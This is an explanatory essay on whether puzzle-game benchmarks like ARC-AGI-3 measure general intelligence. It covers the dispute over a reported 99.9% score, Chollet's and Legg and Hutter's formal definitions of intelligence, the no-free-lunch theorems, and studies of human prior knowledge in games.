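# Do benchmarks that require learning from scratch measure general intelligence?

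## The dispute and its background

A benchmark in AI research is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Most benchmarks cover subjects that people study or work in, such as mathematics, programming or medicine. A few instead put the system in an unfamiliar game without telling it the rules or the goal, and score it on how quickly it works out what to do. The people who build these benchmarks think the score is some evidence of general intelligence, the ability to handle almost any problem rather than one kind. Their critics think it mostly measures skill at the game. The main example is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the benchmark, founded the nonprofit with Mike Knoop.

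The dispute intensified on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI wrote that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, meaning that almost no room for improvement remained. Less than six months earlier, ARC Prize had reported in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI systems scored 0.26% and humans scored 100%. At the press briefing for Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI as capable as people at all kinds of mental work. He ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

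It is not entirely clear how much that claim rested on the game score, which was one of several pieces of evidence for it. Brockman announced the saturated benchmark on social media the same day, but the launch post lists ARC-AGI-3 among dozens of other results, and Information Age reported that Brockman put particular weight on Astra's skill at operating a computer. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore simplifies somewhat when it has OpenAI declaring the AGI era "on the strength of" the 99.9%. Brockman also kept the claim vague, and it was not a formal declaration. When a reporter asked whether it was one, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report that Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

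In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which makes the test, called the result a major milestone but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It explained that the games have a tightly bounded format, moves that always have the same effect, and fixed goals, none of which is true of the world outside. Knoop wrote separately that the evidence for AGI was lacking.

ARC Prize had also tested Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls the model's input, the information it keeps between moves and the tools it can use. Astra's best result was 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with the other.

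### Playing one of the games

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys and an undo, and in some games can also click on a cell. Nothing on the screen explains the game, so the player presses keys, watches what moves, and starts to guess which block they control and which lines are walls. In a game that ARC Prize labels tu93, the player has to discover by moving around that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize keeps the games' proper names secret because a name could reveal the goal.

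The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes finish it. It serves as a wordless tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. People finish most of the games within a few minutes. A player loses points for using far more moves than people typically need, even after winning.

### The case for unfamiliar tasks

A system can do well at a task by working out the answer or by already having it, either because a programmer built it in or because something very similar turned up in training. The result alone doesn't show which happened. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, made this point in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* with programs that play chess and Go superbly but cannot go on to learn English. Kamradt defines intelligence as the ability to learn new things. If that is right, a long list of skills is little evidence of intelligence,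 since each of them might be stored. The way to test for intelligence is to set a task whose answer could not have been built in or learned in training.

Such a test also has to control the player's priors, which are the knowledge or built-in assumptions that a learner has before it meets the task. No learner starts with nothing, so the designers of ARC-AGI-3 tried to restrict the games to priors that everyone shares. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists objects, simple geometry, everyday physics and the idea that some things act on purpose. It bans letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

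On this view, the pointlessness of the goal is an advantage. The same paper argues that current models can automate a field once they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers, and that companies will pay for both wherever they expect a return. Companies are therefore most likely to have trained models for useful tasks, which makes those tasks poor evidence of an ability to learn. Nobody had a commercial reason to train a model on a game that did not exist last year, at least until the game became a famous benchmark, which created a separate problem. The early failures are consistent with this argument. Kamradt says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that models would mistake a game for Battleships or Pac-Man and then be unable to correct the mistake.

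ARC Prize's staff do not claim that an AI system that beats the games is generally intelligent. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer they hired for the project, told Push to Talk that solving the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived, but that while it remained unsolved "you can be very confident that we don't have AGI". Kamradt's looser definition of AGI has the same implication. He says we will have AGI when nobody can come up with a problem that people can solve and AI cannot. By that definition, failing one such problem is enough to rule out AGI, but solving it leaves open whether there are others.

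This is a very strong claim about failure, though a modest one about success. Under it, a system that fails one collection of homemade puzzle games lacks general intelligence, whatever else it can do.

### The case against the arbitrary goal

Critics start from what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. By itself, a score on coloured-grid games with hidden goals shows only how well the test-taker finds the goals of such games. Calling the benchmark "AGI" does not make it a measure of general intelligence. That would require evidence that scores correlate with other signs of general intelligence.

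In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, applied this point to Astra. Johnson thinks a high score can establish that a system is strong on that benchmark, but cannot by itself establish that the system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, thinks the test does measure fluid intelligence (solving new problems without relying on learned knowledge) and efficient adaptation, but that this is one part of intelligence among many. Walsh doubts that there will ever be a single test for general intelligence.

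Both were objecting to a conclusion that people drew from success, but the argument should apply equally well to conclusions from failure. If we can infer little beyond the games from full marks, it is hard to see why we could infer much more from a zero. Donkers can treat failure as decisive only by adding the premise that anything with general intelligence must be able to manage these games. That may be true, and ARC Prize's main support for it is that ordinary people manage them.

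The other half of the critics' case concerns what does show generality. Earlier in 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a *Nature* commentary that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent machines already exist. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* introduced their case to philosophers. In a passage that Tech Policy Press quotes, they define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability. Breadth means being able to do things in many domains, from mathematics to practical reasoning, and depth means doing them well. They give a calculator and a chess program as examples that fall short. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard.

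Chen and colleagues rely on cumulative evidence rather than one decisive test. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes their method as a series of increasingly demanding levels. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues think the leading language models have passed the first two, and they point out that we judge other people in the same way.

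That comparison gives the critics their best argument. Suppose a doctor who speaks three languages, runs a clinic and does the accounts tries an unfamiliar board game and makes no progress. We would conclude that the doctor is bad at that game, or that the game is strange, not that the doctor lacks general intelligence. Likewise, a system that does thousands of useful tasks well has already shown its range, and one contrived failure is little evidence against it.

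Critics can reply that the doctor's range could not have come from memorising millions of worked examples, whereas a language model's might have. Tech Policy Press made a similar objection to the *Nature* commentary, arguing that we have no concrete way to know when a language model has got beyond superficial engagement with a subject. The two sides seem to disagree mainly about whether breadth is enough. Defenders of the games think that, without a test of novelty, a system's breadth could be entirely memorised. Defenders of breadth think that once a system has enough abilities, how it acquired them no longer matters.

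Some people accept neither kind of evidence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that impressive performance on tasks, including fluency across many domains, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, was also unwilling to take Astra's game score as proof. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the result "great and impressive" but asked how robust the ability behind it was.

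The camps also overlap. Walsh thinks that no single test can establish AGI, but has also argued as Kamradt does, that a claim that a machine is general fails if something easy for people is hard for the machine. Walsh offered to eat a hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

### The precedent of chess

AI researchers once had similar hopes for chess. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of the field, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In 1990 John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", compared chess with the fruit fly, crediting the comparison to the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are cheap and breed fast, and because what is true of them is often true of other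 animals. Chess was supposed to play the same role in the study of thinking.

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It relied largely on custom chess chips to examine around 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing but play chess. John McCarthy complained that year that computer chess researchers had behaved like geneticists who concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies.

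Both sides can use the Deep Blue match to support their position. Critics treat it as the standard example of a high score that did not carry over to other tasks. They argue that chess looked like a test of intelligence because people need intelligence to play it well, but a machine turned out not to need it. Chollet's side replies that the game was familiar to Deep Blue's engineers, who knew the rules and the goal in advance and built their own knowledge of chess into the machine, so the match measured their intelligence more than Deep Blue's. For this reason, Chollet's side favors testing AI systems on games that their developers have not seen.

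I think the parallel with Astra breaks down at a different point.

Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas the model that finished these games also writes software and, according to OpenAI, helped prove a new result about the gaps between prime numbers. It is still unclear how much the game score adds to this evidence of the model's broad abilities.

### From a score to general intelligence

Getting from "it scored 99.9%" to "it is generally intelligent" takes several steps, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject others:

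1. General intelligence is the ability to learn new things efficiently, and a wide range of existing skills is not the same thing.
2. The games are new to the machine in roughly the sense in which they are new to a person, so that neither starts with a large advantage in prior knowledge.
3. Finding an arbitrary goal on a coloured grid draws on the same ability as learning a new job or a new language.
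4. Counting moves against a human baseline captures that ability, and the final percentage means what it appears to mean.
5. The score belongs to the model, and the harness did not supply the part that mattered.
6. The result carries beyond the games. This is really two claims, that a low score rules general intelligence out and that a high score is good evidence for it, and they need separate arguments.
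7. Performance across a broad range of other tasks agrees with the score, or there is a good reason to trust the score when it does not.

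## Defining intelligence by learning or by range of success

The first step in that chain is to define general intelligence. No experiment can show that it means learning new things efficiently rather than doing many things well, but defining each idea precisely shows what its supporters are committed to. Chollet wrote a formula for learning efficiency in 2019, in the paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, had written one for range of success in 2007. The two formulas look quite different but use the same branch of mathematics. Their shared weakness is that neither can be used to rank two systems until someone has decided which tasks count and how much weight each gets.

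### How to buy a skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) concludes from the history of chess programs that a machine's skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. Skill at chess does indicate intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing the game, and a good human player must have learned it with an ability that would have worked on many other tasks.

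Developers can give a machine skill by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or by supplying data. For example, a program could store every situation it has met in a video game along with a good move, then copy the move from the most similar stored situation when it meets a new one. This program would learn in a sense, but its ability to handle unfamiliar situations would depend on a fixed measure of similarity that more data never improves. With enough recorded play, it would still master any video game, because it would have a close match for every situation.

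Chollet's real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years' worth of play. It played only a version of the game with 16 of the 100-odd characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

Success on Chollet's own puzzles has also depended partly on large amounts of training data. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* that the winners of the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%.

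### Chollet's formula

If people can raise a system's skill by giving it more prior knowledge or practice, a measure of intelligence has to correct for both. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and how much the tasks demand beyond what it practised.

In the formal version, the learner responds to situations from a task during training, gets feedback and produces a "skill program", which is a frozen routine for doing that task. An evaluation then runs the program on further situations. Skill is a property of the program, and intelligence is a property of the learner that produced it.

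To put everything on one scale, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, also called Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. There is also a relative version, the length of the shortest program that outputs one thing when you hand it another thing for free. If having X lets you write Y in a few extra bits, then X already contained most of Y. Now take the shortest program that does a task well enough, and call it the solution. The formula needs three fractions of it:

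- Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the learner already contained before training started.
- Experience (E) is the relevant information that training gave the learner and that was new to it at the time, added up step by step and divided by the length of the solution.
- Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that is still missing when you have both the untrained learner and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training.

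Generalisation difficulty, the least intuitive of these, reflects how much a task requires beyond the shortest rule that fits the training data. Suppose a learner must label points on a line, and its training examples are −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero". That rule fails if the evaluation includes −0.1, whose correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because it keeps information that the shortest rule discards. Generalisation difficulty is zero when the shortest rule is good enough for the evaluation.

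The formula is:

Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value somebody places on solving it. C is a course of training that brings the learner to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum leaves out courses of training that fail, so a learner that reaches the level only half the time loses about half the credit.

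In a made-up example, two learners each start with a fifth of the solution to a puzzle, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first solves it after learning another fifth from experience, so its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 1. The second has to learn three fifths, so its score is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.5. A third program has the entire solution built in. It solves the puzzle perfectly but has nothing left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty is 0 and so is its score.

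The formula hardly penalises knowledge that is irrelevant to the task, so a program that plays a maze game would score almost the same if it also knew French.

### What nobody can compute

All three fractions depend on algorithmic complexity, which is not computable. You can often find a short program for something, but no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. To use the formula exactly, you would need the shortest solution to the task, and the shortest route to that solution from the learner's starting state and from its state after every step of training. Somebody has to choose the other terms, ω and θ, so computing power doesn't help with them.

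Chollet acknowledges that fully quantifying a system's prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and calls for a "computable approximation". In practice, he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, to see which needs less experience to reach the same level. This works reasonably well for two people but is much harder with a language model. Everything the model learned before playing a new puzzle game counts in the formula as part of its starting state, and nobody knows how much of the game's solution that state already contains.

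The paper *ARC-AGI-3* restates the definition as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and measures efficiency by counting moves. The move count stands in for experience, since each move gives the player one more look at the game. The designers tried to hold prior knowledge constant by limiting the games to core knowledge, the basic concepts that people seem to have from infancy.

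For generalisation difficulty, the designers relied on novelty, and one of their checks is a rough, workable version of relative complexity. They asked whether a single program could solve two of their games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This is a sensible way to avoid making the same game twice, but it compares the games with one another, whereas Chollet's formula measures how much of the solution the player already has. Astra's 99.9% score therefore corresponds to only one term of the formula and depends on the designers having controlled the others, so it is not an estimate of the quantity Chollet defined.

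### Legg and Hutter's sum over environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence from the past century had in common. In their summary, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, it is best to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

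Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

The agent π is a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Each μ is an environment, and E (different from Chollet's E) is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference machine. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

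Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. An agent therefore gets most of its score from simple environments.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally, because there are infinitely many of them and equal positive weights would have an infinite sum. They gave simpler environments more weight because they think that preferring the simplest explanation is part of being intelligent. On an IQ test, for example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. A polynomial can also fit those four numbers and continue with 58, but that answer would be marked wrong. Agents that assume the simple pattern do well on average when simpler environments have more weight.

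Deep Blue does badly under this definition because chess, a fairly complex environment, has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't collect reward reliably anywhere else. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would score below a crude program that keeps a table of which action has produced the best reward after each observation. They are surprisingly unsure how well people would score. They write that much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses, so a person's universal intelligence may not be that high compared with some machine learning algorithms.

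This formula isn't computable either, for the same reason as Chollet's. Legg and Hutter say they offer a definition, not a test, and suggest approximating it by running an agent through a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness took up the problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and noted that building a practical test from the definition is "not straightforward".

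### The giant lookup table

The two definitions differ most clearly over a thought experiment. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an impractically large table of stored answers. Many people feel that such a machine would not be intelligent, however good the conversation. Legg and Hutter "simply do not care" whether a system uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table, if it really does succeed across a wide range of environments. For Chollet, the table is the standard example of skill without intelligence. The same disagreement divides defenders of breadth from defenders of novel games.

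In practice the gap is narrower than this suggests. An agent in Legg and Hutter's setting does not know which environment it is in and has to find out by acting. It will often miss rewards in the meantime, so fast learners score higher. Legg and Hutter also write that handling a difficult problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, which is close to Chollet's view. The two definitions differ most on systems that start with an enormous amount of stored knowledge. Chollet's measure divides by the part of that knowledge that is relevant to the task, while Legg and Hutter's makes no such correction. Today's language models are systems of this kind, so the choice of definition matters a lot for them.

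By Chollet's ratio, a quick ten-year-old could easily come out as more intelligent than an experienced surgeon who learns slowly, but learning quickly is only one of the things people mean by intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 paper written as a dialogue, one speaker similarly doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, while accepting that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet would probably not object, since he wrote that his definition is meant to be useful and does not claim to be the one true definition.

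The first step of the inference therefore depends on what we want to know. Learning efficiency is the right quantity for predicting how a system will cope with a job that nobody prepared it for. But if we want to know how many jobs it can do now, how it got its skills hardly matters, and neither its learning efficiency nor its game score answers the question.

### Neither definition escapes choosing the tasks

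Take two agents and two classes of environment, say short puzzles and long projects. Agent A scores 0.9 on the puzzles and 0.2 on the projects. Agent B scores 0.5 on both. Which is more intelligent depends entirely on the weights:

| Weight on puzzles and on projects | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The order flips when the puzzles' weight falls below three sevenths, or about 0.43. Nothing about either agent has changed.

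Counting every possible problem equally does not avoid the difficulty, because every method then does equally well overall. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showing that whatever an algorithm gains on one class of problems, it loses on another. Suppose each box in a long row either holds a prize or is empty, and you have opened ten and found ten prizes. If every arrangement of prizes is equally likely, the eleventh box is as likely to be empty as full, so a searcher who expects the run to continue will do no better overall than one who expects it to end. Learning works only when past results help predict future ones, which they don't do in most of the logically possible arrangements.

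Some critics use these theorems to reject the idea of general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that the theorems rule out any definition that claims true generality, and that a definition based on what humans can do is not really general. In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS", according to The Decoder. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, though he accepted that the theorems constrain any practical, finite system.

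Hassabis has the stronger argument. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that methods perform equally on a finite set of problems only if all the problems are equally likely and the set includes every shuffled version of each one. Sets of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet these conditions. Legg and Hutter defend their own formula the same way, since its weights, 2^(−K), are very far from equal. The theorems do establish the more modest point, made in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), that any claim that a system learns "in general" presupposes some distribution of tasks, stated or not.

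Weighting environments by 2^(−K) was appealing because it seemed to let simplicity, rather than human taste, choose the distribution. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity as a way of weighting them. Even if we accept that appeal, K, the length of the shortest program for an environment, depends on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language. Switching languages changes K by no more than the length of a translator between the two, but because K is in the exponent, a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

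Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of weights can distort scores. For any agent that a computer can run, they construct a set of weights, still legitimate under the rules, in which a heavily weighted environment gives zero reward forever to any agent that departs from the chosen one's behaviour. If the chosen agent is one that does nothing, it can score as close to the maximum as you like. The choice of reference machine can also ruin the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the test use the same machine. If the test uses a different machine, AIXI's first move can send it to an environment with no reward, where its score is close to zero. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter himself helped define, is "entirely subjective".

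If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, no weights could reverse their order. In the example above, an agent that scored 0.9 on both classes would beat B however we weighted them. Leike and Hutter also show that no such pair of agents exists across all computable environments, because for any agent you can write an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival.

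These are existence proofs, and they rely on strange reference machines that Leike and Hutter call unnatural. They do not show that a sensible change of machine would put Deep Blue above a person. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and they may be right. But nobody has managed to say what a natural machine is. The mathematician Markus Müller looked for a distribution over machines that would single out the natural ones and found that no such distribution exists. One could require a short translator to some standard machine, but one would still have to choose the standard machine.

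Chollet argues that people are general only within limits, much as a very fit person can run, swim and climb but cannot survive on Venus. We are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map but bad at finding the longest one, and we cannot pack shapes in four dimensions. Since human intelligence is itself specialised, he concludes that the only scope we can meaningfully assess is the range of tasks that matter to humans. He acknowledges that which tasks we value is "entirely subjective", and his measure uses ω to represent the value placed on each task.

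This is more honest than looking for a neutral weighting, but taken literally it gives the games in ARC-AGI-3 an ω close to zero. Chollet writes that a measure of human-like intelligence would place no value on tasks irrelevant to human experience, and nobody needs these games solved. A score on them can therefore matter only as evidence of an ability that is also used in tasks people value.

### People against a simple learning program

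In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) used a test derived from the universal definition to compare 20 doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department with Q-learning. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and adjusts the entry after every move. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues wrote that they did not consider it very intelligent.

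Each player went through seven small environments of three to nine randomly connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around them in fixed, repeating patterns. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited and Evil left negative ones, and the player had to work out which was which and where to go. The smallest environment lasted 20 moves and the largest 80, with 350 moves across all seven. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a player moving at random would average 0. Human players saw coloured squares and neutral symbols that didn't show which character was Evil.

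Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.506).

With only 20 people, this does not prove that people and Q-learning were equal. But the published test statistic implies a 95% interval from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, so a large human advantage is unlikely. If the test measured general intelligence, one would expect university staff to beat a small table of numbers by a wide margin.

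Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame the universal distribution. In their view, it gives too much weight to very simple patterns and excludes rich interaction, so people cannot use their strengths. They recommend environments that react to the player, include social interaction with other agents and let players build on earlier knowledge.

Some of the details support them. They had tuned two of Q-learning's settings in advance, and the best value for the setting that controls foresight was 0.35, so a reward two moves later counts for about 12% as much as an immediate one. If an almost completely short-sighted player does best, planning could have helped little in these environments. Rewards also fell as the patterns became more complex, and the correlation was stronger for Q-learning (−0.444) than for people (−0.257), as you would expect if people coped better with complexity.

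That last piece of evidence is weak, though. People's scores were more scattered, which lowers a correlation even when the decline is just as steep. People did not outperform Q-learning in the larger environments either, and they found some of the most complex patterns very difficult. The researchers even suspected that longer sessions would favour Q-learning.

A bigger problem with the explanation is that the experiment did not really use the universal distribution. The researchers fixed the sizes of the environments, generated the patterns with a simple random procedure and made Good and Evil ignore the player. Rich interaction was missing at least partly because they had left it out. They also did not run the same players on a second set of environments with different weights, which they would have needed to do to find out whether the weighting was to blame.

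Tuning may also explain Q-learning's result. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried 400 combinations of settings, each for 1,000 sessions in random environments with episodes of 10,000 moves. The people had 350 moves and no practice. The researchers acknowledge that the tuning helped Q-learning, and it looks like a case of developers using extra data to increase a system's skill.

But Chollet's formula would not put the people ahead here. Choosing one of 400 combinations gives the program fewer than nine bits of information, so the tuned program still knew very little when it started, and surely less than an adult who has spent decades watching things move in patterns. Chollet writes that if two systems reach the same skill with the same experience, the one with less prior knowledge is more intelligent. On a rough reading, Q-learning at least ties with the university staff under both definitions,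 as long as these seven environments are the scope. Nearly everyone would say that this makes them the wrong environments, but neither formula provides a way to determine that.

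## What learning from scratch means when people bring prior knowledge

The second assumption in inferring general intelligence from a game score is that the games are about as new to the machine as they are to a person. Neither starts from nothing, so "learning from scratch" can only mean learning a particular game's rules and goal with the help of everything else the player knows. People bring more of that knowledge to a simple game than they tend to notice.

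### What people know before they start

The idea of core knowledge comes from developmental psychology. *Core knowledge* (Spelke and Kinzler, 2007) describes four systems, which deal with objects, agents, number and place. Infants expect an object to hold together, to move along an unbroken path and to affect other things only by touching them. They expect agents to pursue goals by efficient means. A rough sense of number lets a six-month-old tell two large groups apart when one is twice the size of the other, and a sense of place lets a disoriented child get their bearings from the shape of a room.

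There is fairly good evidence that people don't get these concepts from school or culture. Newly hatched chicks show some of the same expectations about objects before they have seen anything. Infants can keep about three objects in mind at once, and adult humans and monkeys have a similar limit, which suggests that they all use the same system. The Mundurukú, an Amazonian people with no words for exact numbers above three, compare large quantities as accurately as educated French adults do. Spelke's *Precis of What Babies Know* later extended the list to at least six systems, including one for social beings.

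*ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's tasks rely only on core knowledge because they are meant to test innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge. A player who recognised a picture of a key, for example, would know to look for a lock, and would have less to learn than someone who had never seen a key. The benchmark therefore bans recognisable pictures as well as letters and numbers, and its developers try to avoid any resemblance to existing video games.

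They don't keep to core knowledge quite as strictly as this suggests. Their list of permitted concepts includes gravity, momentum, symmetry and rotation, which are not among the principles Spelke and Kinzler describe, and leaves out the sense of number. Some of the games also use conventions from other video games. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, analyses the opening screen of a public game called ls20, where a bar at the edge shrinks with every move and three small squares stand for lives. An adult who has played video games would probably understand these conventions, but no infant would.

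Banwait also wrote a program that uses conventions like these to guess what each object is for. On 23 other ARC-AGI-3 games, its guesses were right 6% to 50% of the time, so the conventions may not help much from one game to the next. Still, the games seem to rely on what nearly every adult knows, a looser standard than what every infant knows.

Core knowledge also makes human intelligence look less general. Spelke and Kinzler conclude that the human mind is not a single, general-purpose learning system, and that people learn some things readily and others with difficulty. People readily learn games about objects and agents.

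### Removing the meaning from a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on prior knowledge by hiding the cues it relies on, one kind at a time. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. Then they redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or the shortest route through it. A different group of 120 people played each version with the arrow keys, without being told the goal.

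| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as a coin for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Space filled with textures, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
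| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures of both, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players had recognised the goal from the pictures, and without the pictures they had to search for it.

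People could still search well by going to whatever stood out from the background. The decoys ruined this strategy, because almost every spot on the platforms now stood out. Players did about as badly when they could no longer assume that things that look alike behave alike, since learning to climb one ladder didn't help them climb the next. Dubey and colleagues therefore rank the idea of an object as the most important prior and similarity second. Knowing what particular things are, and which surfaces one can walk on or climb, mattered less. Infants seem to acquire these abilities in roughly the same order, although with so few items the match could easily be luck.

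When every clue was hidden, players moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many people gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute average is probably too low, because those who quit were presumably doing worse than those who stayed.

Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error from rewards, to check that the redrawn games were not simply harder to see. They added a form of curiosity that encourages it to explore, and used a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. The algorithm took about 4 million key presses to solve the original version of this smaller game. It did not do significantly worse when the researchers hid the meanings, the objects or the walkable surfaces, since it had no prior knowledge of these to lose. It did need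 nearly twice as many key presses when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network was designed to treat the same pattern alike wherever it appears on the screen. That design is a form of prior knowledge, so the algorithm did not start completely blank. The key press counts are averages over successful runs only, so they may not show whether a version made the algorithm fail more often.

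People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, over a thousand times fewer than the algorithm. Hiding all the visual clues in the larger game slowed people down by a factor of about 11. If the two games are at all comparable, people kept most of their advantage without those clues. The remaining advantage was not necessarily due to better learning ability, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves you left and that a game has a goal. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

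ARC-AGI-3 is closest to the version with plain coloured blocks. It removes the meanings of things, which matter moderately to people, but keeps distinct objects and visual similarity, which matter most. If its designers had scattered decoys over every grid, people would presumably have done much worse, even though they were just as intelligent.

### Giving a machine human assumptions

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compared how quickly people and a deep reinforcement learning system learned four simple Atari video games. The system uses a large neural network to learn by trial and error. Within a few minutes, people passed the score the system had reached after 115 hours of play. Tsividis and colleagues called this comparison unfair because people already have a working visual system, while the machine has to learn to see.

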